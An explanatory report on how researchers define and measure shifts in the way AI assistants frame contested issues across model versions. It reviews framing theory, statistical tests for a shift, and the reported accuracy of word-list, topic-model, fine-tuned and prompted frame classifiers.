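# Measuring Shifts in How AI Assistants Frame Contested Issues Across Model Versions

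## What is framing, and what counts as a shift in it?

Framing is the choice of what to stress, what to leave out and what to connect when presenting an issue. Communication researchers have studied it for decades in news coverage and political speech. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also frame issues when they answer questions about taxes, abortion or immigration, and their developers keep replacing the underlying models. A new version can get every fact right and still present an issue differently from the old one. To measure that change, researchers need to define what a frame is and decide how much two versions must differ for the difference to count as a shift.

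Suppose someone asks an assistant to explain the debate over rent control. Here are two invented answers:

> Rent control is mostly a question of whether people can stay in their homes. Tenants in controlled flats move out less often, and many of them are old or poor. Some landlords sell flats they would otherwise have let, and rents in uncontrolled buildings rise a little.

> Rent control is mostly a question of how many homes there are to rent. Some landlords sell flats that they would otherwise have let, and rents in uncontrolled buildings rise a little. Tenants in controlled flats move out less often, and many of them are old or poor.

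The two answers consist of the same sentences in a different order, apart from the opening line. Neither recommends or opposes rent control. But the tenant answer is mainly about displacement, with the landlords' reaction as a side effect, while the supply answer is mainly about a shortage, with the protected tenants as an afterthought.

### Entman's definition

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to select certain parts of a "perceived reality" and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can make a point more salient by where they put it, by repeating it, or by tying it to a familiar symbol.

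Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. It presented certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. This frame performs all four functions, but not every frame does. A single sentence can perform several functions, though many sentences perform none.

Omitting information can also frame an issue. Bell and Entman (2011) studied American television news about George W. Bush's tax cuts and found that broadcasters presented the cuts in terms of economic growth while neglecting the likelihood of greater inequality. Omissions are hard to measure because finding one requires comparing the text with a list of things it could have mentioned or with another text on the same question. Studies that compare versions of an assistant already have that other text,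 since the old version's answers show what the new one has dropped.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished "frames in communication", which appear in texts, from "frames in thought", which people hold in their heads. A comparison of assistants' answers concerns only frames in communication. Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone.

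### Emphasis and equivalence

Druckman also distinguished two kinds of framing that researchers had been calling by one name. Equivalence framing rewords the same information, such as by describing 5% unemployment as 95% employment. In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a disease programme that would save 200 of 600 lives, but only 22% chose the identical programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Emphasis framing, which is how the rent control answers differ, stresses some considerations over others. For example, a speaker can discuss a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, which are not logically equivalent.

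Some researchers think emphasis framing is too loose an idea to be useful. In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) urged their colleagues to abandon the general label "framing" and refocus on its original theoretical foundations. They argued that if any difference in content can be a frame, a "framing effect" might only mean that one message contained a better argument. They also complained that researchers call virtually any category of content a "frame" without asking how it would affect an audience.

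The usual reply is that equivalence covers too little. In *News framing*, the communication scholar Claes de Vreese (2005) pointed out that most political issues cannot be reduced to two identical scenarios. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case about journalism. The worry about persuasion matters less than it seems when comparing versions of an assistant, because it concerns experiments on audiences. A researcher who reports that answers now lead with housing supply is not claiming anything about why readers change their minds.

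The complaint about arbitrary categories does apply here. De Vreese cites four criteria from Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson that help address it. A frame should have identifiable conceptual and linguistic features, occur commonly in practice, be reliably distinguishable from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. "Rent control as a supply problem" plausibly meets these criteria, but "mentions landlords" does not, because it doesn't organise how the issue is presented.

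### Generic and issue-specific frames

De Vreese divided frames into two types, generic and issue-specific. Generic frames can be applied to any issue. Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg, for example, list conflict, human interest, responsibility, morality and economic consequences. Issue-specific frames fit a single topic. For example, a study of newspaper coverage of the US budget deficit used "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis".

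Computational researchers often use the generic list of frames from the Media Frames Corpus, a large collection of US news articles that human annotators labeled by frame. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes the list as having 15 categories, including economic, morality, fairness and equality, crime and punishment, health and safety, quality of life, and a catch-all "other".

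A researcher can use a generic list of frames to test whether a new model version uses economic framing more than the previous one across fifty issues. But generic lists are coarse. Kunjar and colleagues studied American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, found frames that the standard generic lists did not cover, and wrote seven of their own. Issue-specific frames, however, are hard to compare across issues, and researchers who invent a new set for every study can too easily find what they were looking for.

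How a coding scheme records frames matters as much as which frames it lists. Arora and colleagues let a text carry several frames, and their model found an average of 3.6 per news article. If a scheme records only whether each frame is present, the two rent control answers could easily get identical labels, since the same considerations appear in both. Counting the sentences for each frame would barely separate them either, so the scheme has to record which frame leads.

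### Stance, tone, slant, error and agenda

Stance is whether a text favours, opposes or takes no side on a stated target. Tone, or sentiment, is how positive or negative its language is. *Developing a Natural Language Understanding Model to Characterize Cable News Bias* (2023) treats sentiment as a limited guide to stance, because stance depends on context. For example, a gloomy text about evictions may argue enthusiastically for rent control. Neither stance nor tone would distinguish the tenant answer from the supply answer. Entman similarly objected to coders adding up positive and negative remarks, because the tally gives a passing remark the same weight as the main point.

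*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) makes the same argument about language models: how a model expresses a position can reveal bias that stance alone does not capture. However, its framing measure includes sentiment, so a change in that measure could be a change in tone, which is better kept separate from framing.

Slant is the degree to which a text favours one political side, whether by stance, emphasis, tone or omission. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured it in newspapers by asking whether a newspaper's language was closer to that of a congressional Republican or a congressional Democrat. A frame need not favour either side. If an assistant used to discuss nuclear power in terms of accidents and now discusses it in terms of construction costs, the framing has changed, but it is hard to say which party the change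 favours.

Fact-checking will not catch changes in framing. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), a study of nine language models, starts from the concern that model-written headlines and summaries may shift emphasis or tone even when they preserve the facts. Entman noted that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame.

Framing is harder to distinguish from agenda-setting, the idea that the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important the public thinks it is. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes the difference as *whether* we think about an issue versus *how* we think about it. Maxwell McCombs, a founder of agenda-setting research, argued instead that framing is just agenda-setting applied to aspects of an issue. Measuring either one in a text starts with similar counts of how much attention each aspect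 gets, but a frame also connects the aspects. Scheufele and Tewksbury give the example of a news story which suggests that the way to think about taxes is to think about unemployment.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers used to turn a text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. An assistant is the product built around the model. The provider's software usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that most users never see, before the user's question. The software may also add notes from earlier conversations or pages from a web search, and filters may block the answer afterwards. Changing any of these parts can change the framing even if the model stays the same.

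A release is a version that the provider gives a public name. A silent change is an unannounced change to what the provider serves under the same name, such as an edit to the system prompt.

The same model version can give different answers to the same prompt. The software normally picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, which depend on the words already chosen. An answer that happens to begin with tenants will therefore probably keep discussing them. Developers can often set the software to always pick the most probable word, but when two words are almost equally probable, small rounding differences can still change which one it picks. One answer from each version is therefore very weak evidence about whether framing has shifted.

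### Defining a framing shift

Take a prompt panel, meaning a fixed set of prompts that researchers put to every version. Let $p_A(f \mid i)$ be the probability that version A's answer to prompt $i$ has $f$ as its leading frame. The list of frames includes "none" and "refused", so the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the distance between versions A and B is

$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f \left| p_A(f \mid i) - p_B(f \mid i) \right|$$

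This is 0 if the two versions distribute their frames identically and 1 if they never share a frame. Averaging $D_i$ over the panel gives one number for the whole comparison.

Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, only counts from a limited number of answers. Two batches from the *same* version will almost never match exactly, so the measured distance is nearly always above zero. The working definition of a framing shift is therefore a difference between two versions' frame distributions, on the same prompt panel, that is larger than repeated sampling of one version produces.

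Suppose version A leads with housing supply in half of its answers about rent control. Two batches of 100 answers from version A will differ in that share by five or six percentage points on average, and about one pair of batches in twenty will differ by 14 points or more. If version B leads with supply in 58 of 100 answers, the difference could easily be chance, but 70 of 100 would probably reflect a real shift in framing.

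For a whole panel, researchers can estimate the baseline by shuffling. They mix the two versions' answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups, recompute the average distance, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The averaging comes last because combining issues earlier can hide shifts. If a new version leads with supply more often on rent control and less often on zoning, the overall share of supply frames could stay flat even though the framing of both issues changed.

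### Three sources of a shift

This definition leaves the cause open. Entman allowed that communicators frame consciously or unconsciously, and the same goes for companies that train models.

Some shifts will be side effects of training. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) scored language models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's political views with the parties' positions. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties, larger models most of all, and the results also varied with the language of the prompt. The study measures agreement with parties, which is closer to stance than to framing, and it compares different models rather than successive versions of one. But it suggests that a company could unintentionally shift its assistant's politics just by moving to a bigger model.

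Other shifts come from policy, as when a developer decides that its assistant should give the best case for each side and trains or instructs the model accordingly. Some could come from interference, such as an employee editing the system prompt without permission or an outsider planting text where a developer will collect training data. All of these could change the same answers in the same way, so researchers can't identify a shift's source from its size alone.

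### Checking the labels

Everything above assumes that an answer's frame can be identified. When there are thousands of answers, a classifier or language model usually does this. Researchers check its labels against gold labels, which are judgements made by trained human coders using written definitions. Even careful coders sometimes disagree. For an mpox study, two members of Kunjar's team each coded 100 articles for seven frames and agreed on 95% of the decisions after two rounds. The first author's labels became the gold standard.

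Here are invented results for one frame in 200 answers:

| | Gold label: frame present | Gold label: frame absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the frame | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Recall is the share of texts containing the frame that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The wording in Kunjar and colleagues' paper describes a different quantity, the share of unflagged texts that lack the frame. Specificity is the share of texts without the frame that the classifier leaves unflagged, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 55, or 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.76 here. Kunjar and colleagues treat an F1 above 0.7 as generally good.

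Raw agreement is 175 of 200, or 87.5%, but this overstates how well the classifier performs, because two labellers who mostly answer "absent" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. The gold labels mark the frame as present in 25% of answers and the classifier in 27.5%, so they would agree on 61.25% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is $(0.875 - 0.6125)/(1 - 0.6125) = 0.68$. By a common convention, values between 0.6 and 0.8 are "substantial" and higher values are near perfect.

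Some of these numbers depend on how common the frame is. Suppose a new version uses it in only 10 of 200 answers, and the classifier keeps the same recall and specificity. It then flags 8 answers correctly and 19 incorrectly. Precision drops to 30%, F1 to 0.43 and kappa to 0.39, while raw agreement rises to 89.5%. These numbers change only because the frame has become rarer, so precision or kappa measured on the old version's answers no longer applies to the new version's.

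## How are frames detected automatically, and how accurately?

Every automatic method for detecting frames depends on people to define what counts as, for example, an economic frame, and to read enough texts to check the machine's labels. Older methods count words, while newer ones learn from labelled examples or follow written instructions. Accuracy has risen, but unevenly. In one detailed comparison from 2025, a language model matched the human labels almost perfectly on one frame and only moderately on another.

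### Codebooks and labelled corpora

Manual coding needs a set of texts and a codebook, which defines each frame and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Two or more coders read the texts separately and record the frames. The researchers then measure how often the coders agree, talk through the disagreements, tighten the definitions and try again. This produces gold labels, but a few hundred articles can take weeks.

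Much computational work relies on the Policy Frames Codebook, the source of the 15 generic categories described earlier. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) wanted to follow frames over time and across policy areas, so they needed categories that fit any issue. The definitions are short; "Economic", for example, covers costs, benefits and other financial implications.

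Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, applied the codebook to thousands of American newspaper articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Nineteen undergraduates highlighted each passage that suggested a frame and chose one primary frame for the article. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two coders. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, put the corpus's agreement at 0.60. Agreement on the exact passages was far lower, between 0.08 and 0.23 depending on the issue and stage. That measure penalises coders who start a highlight a few words apart, and Card and colleagues consider it too harsh. But the coders also had different thresholds, with one finding an average of 2.0 frames per article and another finding 3.7.

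Practice and feedback increased coders' agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles between the first and last stages of the project. Card and colleagues regard the remaining disagreement as more than error, because readers interpret the same article differently. A classifier's score is therefore hard to interpret, since some of the labels counted as mistakes will be ones that another trained coder would have chosen.

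The Gun Violence Frame Corpus is narrower and more consistently labeled. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 2,990 headlines for *Detecting Frames in News Headlines* (2019), 1,300 of them about gun violence in the United States. Their nine frames include gun control, gun rights, mental health and race, and a headline can have up to two. Two graduate students fell short of the required agreement in their first training round, but in the next they reached an alpha of 0.90 for the first frame and 0.82 for the second. One of them then coded the other 2,790 headlines alone. Agreement was probably higher than the 0.60 for whole articles in large part because a headline has room for little more than one frame.

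Both corpora are in English. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on news articles in nine languages. Entrants did not know what three of the languages were until the test stage. For the framing part, systems had to assign each article one or more of 14 generic frames.

### Word lists

A dictionary method needs a list of words for each frame. A program counts how many of the words occur in a text and assigns the frame if the count passes a threshold. Researchers can write the lists themselves or derive them from labelled texts. Anjalie Field and colleagues did the latter with the Media Frames Corpus, scoring every word $w$ for every frame $F$ by pointwise mutual information:

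$$I(F,w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid F)}{P(w)}$$

Each word gets a score for each frame, which is high if the word is much more common in texts with that frame than in texts generally. The 250 top-scoring words form the frame's list. The method counts an article as using a frame if words from that frame's list appear at least three times. The article's primary frame is the one whose listed words appear most often.

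Liu and colleagues built such lists for their gun violence frames. The lists gave the right primary frame for 40% of the politics headlines and 35% of the mental health headlines. Headlines are hard for a counting method because they contain so few words.

Word lists miss cases even when the task is only to identify who a text is about. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) tested lists of terms for social groups on French headlines. The 26 terms for migrants never flagged a headline wrongly but found only 67% of the relevant ones, and the 14 terms for workers found 49%. Such misses can distort comparisons between versions of an assistant because they depend on vocabulary. If the old version wrote "tenants" and the new one writes "renters", a list with only the first word will wrongly show a collapse in attention to tenants. However, anyone can see why a word list flagged a text,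 and it gives the same result every time.

### Do topic models find frames?

Topic models need no labels. The standard kind treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. An algorithm adjusts the mixtures and probabilities until they fit the words in each text well. The output is a list of typical words for each topic and each topic's share of each text. The researcher must then decide what the topics mean.

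Kunjar and colleagues studied American mpox coverage using BERTopic, a newer topic-modeling method that groups texts with similar meanings and lists each group's characteristic words. One list included "gay", "sex", "aids", "hiv" and "stigma", and another began with "his", "my", "he" and "her". The researchers could match the topics to four of the seven frames that human readers had found in the same coverage.

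Ali and Hassan (2023), in *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)*, object that these methods find topics rather than frames, because they rely on how often words occur and which words occur together. The words in the "stigma" list, for example, could appear both in an article that condemns stigma against gay men and in one that promotes it, though the two articles define the problem in opposite ways.

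Nathan Walter and Yotam Ophir's "analysis of topic model networks" identifies frames from the way topics combine. It starts with an ordinary topic model and links the topics in a network, with stronger links between topics that are spread more similarly across the texts. An algorithm groups strongly linked topics into clusters, and researchers read the texts behind each cluster and interpret it as a frame. Taxes, jobs and business investment might form a growth frame, for instance, although none of them is a frame alone. This comes closer to Entman's idea that a frame connects things. But an article that blames unemployment on taxes would combine the same topics as one that rejects the connection.

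Ali and Hassan instead keep some grammatical information. Their method uses a parser to extract pairs of grammatically related words, such as "teenage gunman" or "shooter kills", and then clusters the pairs. They give the example of American reports that called Somali leaders "warlords", where counting the word wouldn't show whom it described. They developed the method on 100 reports about the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It shows how texts characterise people and organisations, so it would be less useful for rent control, where the frames mostly concern causes and consequences.

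The objection also applies to human-labelled corpora. Jumle, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding frames with BERT* that Ali and Hassan consider a category covering any mention of costs and benefits to be a topic rather than a frame. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) reply in *Framing Migration News with LLMs* that a predefined category can be either. Fairness is the subject of a headline about migrant workers demanding equal pay, while a lack of fairness explains the tensions in a headline about unequal treatment fuelling tensions at work. That seems right, but both headlines get the same label, so a rise in "fairness" could mean that texts mention fairness more often or that they attribute more problems to its absence.

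The objection is weaker when researchers compare two versions of an assistant. News topics change with events, so a mass shooting at a school will put schools in the headlines whatever editors prefer. But two versions answering the same prompt have the same subject, so if one spends more words on landlords, that is a difference in emphasis. A topic model could detect that difference, but not a change from blaming landlords to defending them.

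### Training classifiers on examples

A supervised classifier learns from gold labels. The researcher supplies labelled texts, the program finds patterns that predict the labels, and the trained classifier then labels new texts. One of the simplest is Naive Bayes, which estimates the probability that a text containing words $w_1$ to $w_n$ has frame $F$:

$$P(F \mid w_1,\dots,w_n) \propto P(F)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid F)$$

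A naive Bayes classifier uses only how common the frame is and how often each word appears in texts with and without it. It is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other. This makes it a bag-of-words method, which ignores word order. Kunjar and colleagues point out that adding "not" to a sentence in favour of AI in education leaves its bag of words almost unchanged.

BERT, a neural network that Google researchers published in 2018, represents the same word differently in different sentences because they trained it to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. To detect frames, researchers add a layer that outputs a score for each frame, then train the whole network further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). In the study by Liu and colleagues, BERT labelled 84% of the gun violence headlines correctly, about 36 percentage points more than the word lists.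 It labelled 92% of the 114 race headlines correctly, but only 59% of the 41 society and culture headlines.

With even fewer examples, a classifier may learn nothing. Jumle and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 2,736 paragraphs from web pages about two Swiss pension votes, using Semetko and Valkenburg's five generic frames. F1 was 0.90 or higher for four frames and zero for the fifth, morality, which had only 14 examples. The high scores are a bit suspicious too. A single research assistant labelled all the paragraphs, and when a second person coded 35 of them, the two agreed with a kappa of 0.74. The classifier agreed with the research assistant better than the second person did, so it probably learned that assistant's labelling habits.

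When most text has no frame, finding more examples means going through a lot of it. *Clash of the models* (2026) used the same five frames, and the first thousand paragraphs contained too few examples. The researchers expanded the sample twice, to about three thousand paragraphs, but 68% of them had no frame, and only three of the five frames had enough examples.

*Team SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Wu, 2023) combined several larger relatives of BERT and had the best average rank for framing across the languages in the SemEval competition. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a fact-checking tool whose framing classifier builds on that work. The classifier's macro F1, which counts every frame equally, is about 0.60 across nine languages. Its micro F1, which pools all the decisions and so gives common frames more weight, is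 about 0.62. Both scores are below the 0.7 that Kunjar's team treats as good.

### Prompting a language model

A large language model can label frames without training examples. The researcher gives it the codebook and a text, and it generates a label, often with a short justification. Adding a new frame takes only a new paragraph of instructions, but the results depend on that paragraph's wording.

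Pastorino and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 2,594 gun violence headlines was framed. About half were, according to the gold labels. When they reworded the question, GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.47, while its accuracy rose from 58% to 61%. Those figures imply that GPT-4 flagged about 69% of the headlines with the first wording and about 25% with the second. The rewording hardly changed how well GPT-4 told framed headlines from unframed ones, but it greatly raised the threshold for calling a headline framed. A researcher who reworded the instructions between measuring two versions of an assistant could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a large shift in framing. Adding a definition of framing made the results more stable, but they still varied considerably. GPT-4 also tended to mistake emotional language for framing.

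Codebooks that look alike can produce different labels. Kunjar and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, develop its own codebook from 100 mpox articles. Some of its eleven frames corresponded to five of the seven in the human codebook. One of the others, "neurological complications", is a topic rather than a frame. The model illustrated "global health cooperation" with a sentence about the share of patients who became very unwell. The researchers then had the same model label the same articles with each codebook. On the five matching frames, agreement between the two sets of labels averaged a kappa of only 0.39.

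Lenient scoring can make a model look better at detecting frames than it is. When Arora and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on the Media Frames Corpus, at least one of the model's frames matched a human label in 95.7% of articles. But each article had up to three human labels from a list of 15, and four frames picked at random would match at least one of three labels about 64% of the time. The model's micro F1 of 0.50 is more informative because it accounts for both wrong and missed frames. Of the frames the model assigned, 42% were correct, and it found 62% of those the coders had marked.

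### Seven frames in the mpox coverage

Kunjar and colleagues ran word-based, BERT-style and prompted methods on the same set of 3,314 American news articles about mpox from May to October 2022. The first task was to discard articles that mentioned the disease only in passing, and every method did well. Naive Bayes reached a kappa of 0.90, slightly better than the 0.88 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, because articles about mpox repeat the word "monkeypox".

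Detecting the seven frames was much harder. The test set was the 100 hand-coded articles described earlier, with the first author's second-round labels as the gold standard. The same author labelled 400 more articles for training. The table gives kappa for each frame. The human columns show the two coders' agreement with each other in each round, and the other columns show agreement with the gold labels.

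| Frame | Share of articles | Humans, round 1 | Humans, round 2 | Naive Bayes | DeBERTa | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
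| Racial disparities and the disease's name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Two smaller open models, prompted without examples, scored between DeBERTa (an improved version of BERT) and Claude. Llama averaged 0.46 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.52.

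The trained classifiers did worst on rare frames because they had few examples to learn from. About one article in ten has the global relations frame, so the 240 articles used to train BERT and DeBERTa would contain roughly 24 examples. BERT never flagged the frame, which gave it 90% accuracy but a kappa of zero. On the two most common frames, DeBERTa had enough examples and beat Claude.

Claude had its best results on two of the three rarest frames. Debates over whether "monkeypox" is a racist name, for example, are easy to recognise from a definition. Claude had more trouble with frames that require interpretation, such as preparedness, which covers both calls for aggressive public health measures and resistance to them. Humans also found that frame difficult at first, with a kappa of 0.48, but they improved by discussing what the definition meant. The researchers tried to imitate this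 by giving Llama feedback on its errors, but its average kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.43. Adding a step in which the model judged labels raised recall to 0.97 but cut precision to 0.39, because the model accepted almost everything.

The sexual stigma frame doesn't fit this explanation as well. Humans agreed on it fairly well from the start, yet Claude reached only 0.47. Claude's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 62 of the 100 articles, when only 38 had the frame. For the preparedness frame, it flagged about 22 when 31 had it. Overcounting one frame and undercounting another can distort a comparison between versions if frames become more or less common.

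Kunjar's team concludes that manual coding remains the most reliable method. But the human coders' advantage comes partly from the procedure. They discussed the articles between rounds, and one of them wrote the gold labels, while Claude had only the written codebook. Claude still scored higher than the humans' own first-round agreement. The test set is also small, and Claude's 0.88 on human-interest stories is based on nine articles, of which it found eight.

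### Tests from 2026

Fine-tuned classifiers could still beat prompted models in 2026, at least for narrow frames with many training examples. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting*, Adam, Maier and Kogler (2026) labelled each sentence in 440 Austrian newspaper articles about climate change as presenting a threat, a solution, both or neither. A fine-tuned German BERT model, given each sentence with the one before it, reached an F1 of 0.83 on both frames. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, prompted with detailed coding rules, eight examples and the whole article, reached 0.78.

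These scores would be lower on ordinary newspapers. The test set had roughly equal numbers of positive and neutral sentences, but fewer than a quarter of the sentences in the articles were about threats. At that rate, BERT's precision on threats would fall from 0.80 to about 0.55, assuming its recall and specificity stayed the same.

Generic frames remain much harder for small models. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had Llama 3 8B choose the primary frame of 700 immigration articles from the Media Frames Corpus, with 14 frames equally represented. It matched the gold label 28% of the time when asked directly and 36% when it first had to compare at least two frames. F1 was 0.28 at best. The researchers also asked ten people to choose a frame for each of ten articles, which were selected deliberately so that the model disagreed with the gold label on half of them. Their choices covered three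 to six different frames per article, and for one article nobody chose the gold label. The readers often found the model's reasoning sensible even when they had chosen another frame, so a persuasive justification is weak evidence that a label is right.

Other results from 2026 look far better, but they depend on how the researchers made the gold labels. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) analysed headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Its "stance" categories include blame and reassurance, which are closer to frames in the sense used here. Two human coders agreed with a kappa of only 0.48. A third analyst settled their 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules consistently, and the language model's agreement with the resulting labels was 0.89. The model was therefore good at applying the rules, but the coders disagreed so often that it is unclear whether the rules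 capture what readers would see as blame. The model also undercounted blame by about 17%.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on interpretive coding of posts, though not on frames. The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97–99% of the time. But those labels came from other models, and Haman kept a label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. This removes many of the hard cases, the kind that prompted models had trouble with in the mpox study.

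Neither of the 2026 tests on climate and migration news used a model near the current frontier. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how well the best models now detect frames. But better models will not remove the uncertainty in cases where careful readers disagree.

### From news to assistants' answers

A classifier can lose accuracy when the headlines change subject. Pastorino and colleagues fine-tuned the model FLAN-T5 on the gun violence headlines, where it was 79% accurate, but it was only 69% accurate on 157 headlines about other subjects. An assistant's answers differ even more from the training data, because they are often hedged, arranged as lists and balanced between two sides. Jumle and colleagues mention AI chatbots as a reason for building their classifier, but they tested it on web pages.

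A classifier could detect some frames in an answer just because the answer presents two sides. Jumle's coders marked a conflict frame if a paragraph referred to any disagreement between two sides, including two viewpoints. In news, this definition identifies stories presented as fights, but an assistant that writes "supporters argue" and "critics argue" would meet it in nearly every answer on a contested issue. If the next version dropped that format, the classifier would detect far less conflict framing even if the new answers discussed the same considerations.

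The Media Frames Corpus includes a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial that reads almost like an assistant's answer. It explains that some economists think immigration brings a net gain, others think it brings a net loss, and both sides have rational arguments. Card and colleagues print two coders' labels for the editorial. The coders agreed on the economic passages, but where the editorial mentions the arguments of people who oppose illegal immigration, one marked policy prescription and the other marked public opinion. Assistants often attribute arguments to unnamed groups, so a codebook for their answers needs a rule about whether to label the argument or the fact that people hold it.

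Lists cause a different problem. In the mpox study, a frame counted as present if it appeared at least once anywhere in an article. By that rule, an answer with eight bullet points might contain eight frames, so the labels would rarely distinguish two model versions. Asking for the primary frame is better, but some lists don't have one, and a classifier trained on articles that all have a primary frame will pick one anyway. Adam and colleagues found that BERT did substantially better when it also saw the preceding sentence, which in a news story usually leads into the next. In a list of pros and cons, that context can mislead the classifier because the preceding sentence may belong to the opposing argument.

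Hedging causes the most trouble for methods that count words. "Rent control reduces supply" and "some economists worry that rent control may reduce supply, though the evidence is mixed" both match a list of words used to detect a supply frame, although the second sentence may come from an answer that mentions the concern only to play it down.

Prompted models should do better, since they haven't been fine-tuned on labeled news. GPT-4 was about 80% accurate on Pastorino's mixed headlines and roughly 65% on the gun violence ones, but the higher figure overstates its accuracy because the framed headlines in the mixed set came from a website that collects striking examples. A prompted model also still needs a codebook, and most existing codebooks are for news. Some researchers have begun to assess framing in generated text. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) does so for summaries of news articles,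 but these still resemble news.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to this report's subject because it used models to code assistants' replies to users who push back, though it coded conduct rather than frames. It credits the improvement in its machine coding to the codebook rather than to the coders' general ability. A machine coder passed its test by agreeing with the other humans better than a left-out human did. Four of six machine coders passed against the humans' original labels, but no single one passed after the study's author had ruled on disputed labels. In the measles study, the model agreed closely with labels that a third analyst had settled. A reported kappa therefore means little unless the study explains who settled the disagreements and how.

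The safest course is to make new gold labels from assistants' answers. Kunjar and colleagues recommend first coding 50 to 100 texts by hand and checking whether two people reach a kappa of 0.6 before discussing their labels. If they don't, the frame is difficult, and even a combination of models may reach only moderate agreement. For a comparison between versions, the sample should include answers from both. If a frame appears in one answer in ten, a random sample of 100 answers will contain only about ten examples, and each one the classifier misses will lower its measured recall by about ten percentage points. Researchers can oversample a rare frame, as *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* did with blame, as long as they correct for this when they estimate how common the frame is.

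## What do stance and agenda measures add?

Stance detection identifies which side an answer takes, and agenda measures show how much of the answer each consideration gets, neither of which a frame label shows. Researchers developed both methods for tweets and news, and both need adjusting for an assistant's answers.

### Stance detection

A stance detector takes a text and a target and outputs a label, usually "favour", "against" or "none". The target can be a person, a policy or a claim, and the text need not mention it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, from which readers can infer opposition to Donald Trump. The label also depends on how researchers word the target, so a tweet that favours "legalization of abortion" is labelled "against" when the target is "pro-life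 movement".

These tweets formed the test for a 2016 competition, SemEval-2016 Task 6. The five targets were atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, legal abortion and the claim that climate change is a real concern. At least eight crowd workers labelled most tweets, and the researchers set aside the 28% on which fewer than 60% of the workers agreed. Nineteen teams entered systems, with 2,914 tweets for training and 1,249 for testing. The score was the average of two F1 values:

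$$F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{F_{\text{favour}} + F_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, note that leaving "none" out of the score stops a system from scoring well just because that label is common. Texts labelled "none" still affect the score indirectly, since mistaking one for "against" lowers the precision of "against". The winning team scored 67.8, and Mohammad's team later reached 70.3 with a simpler classifier.

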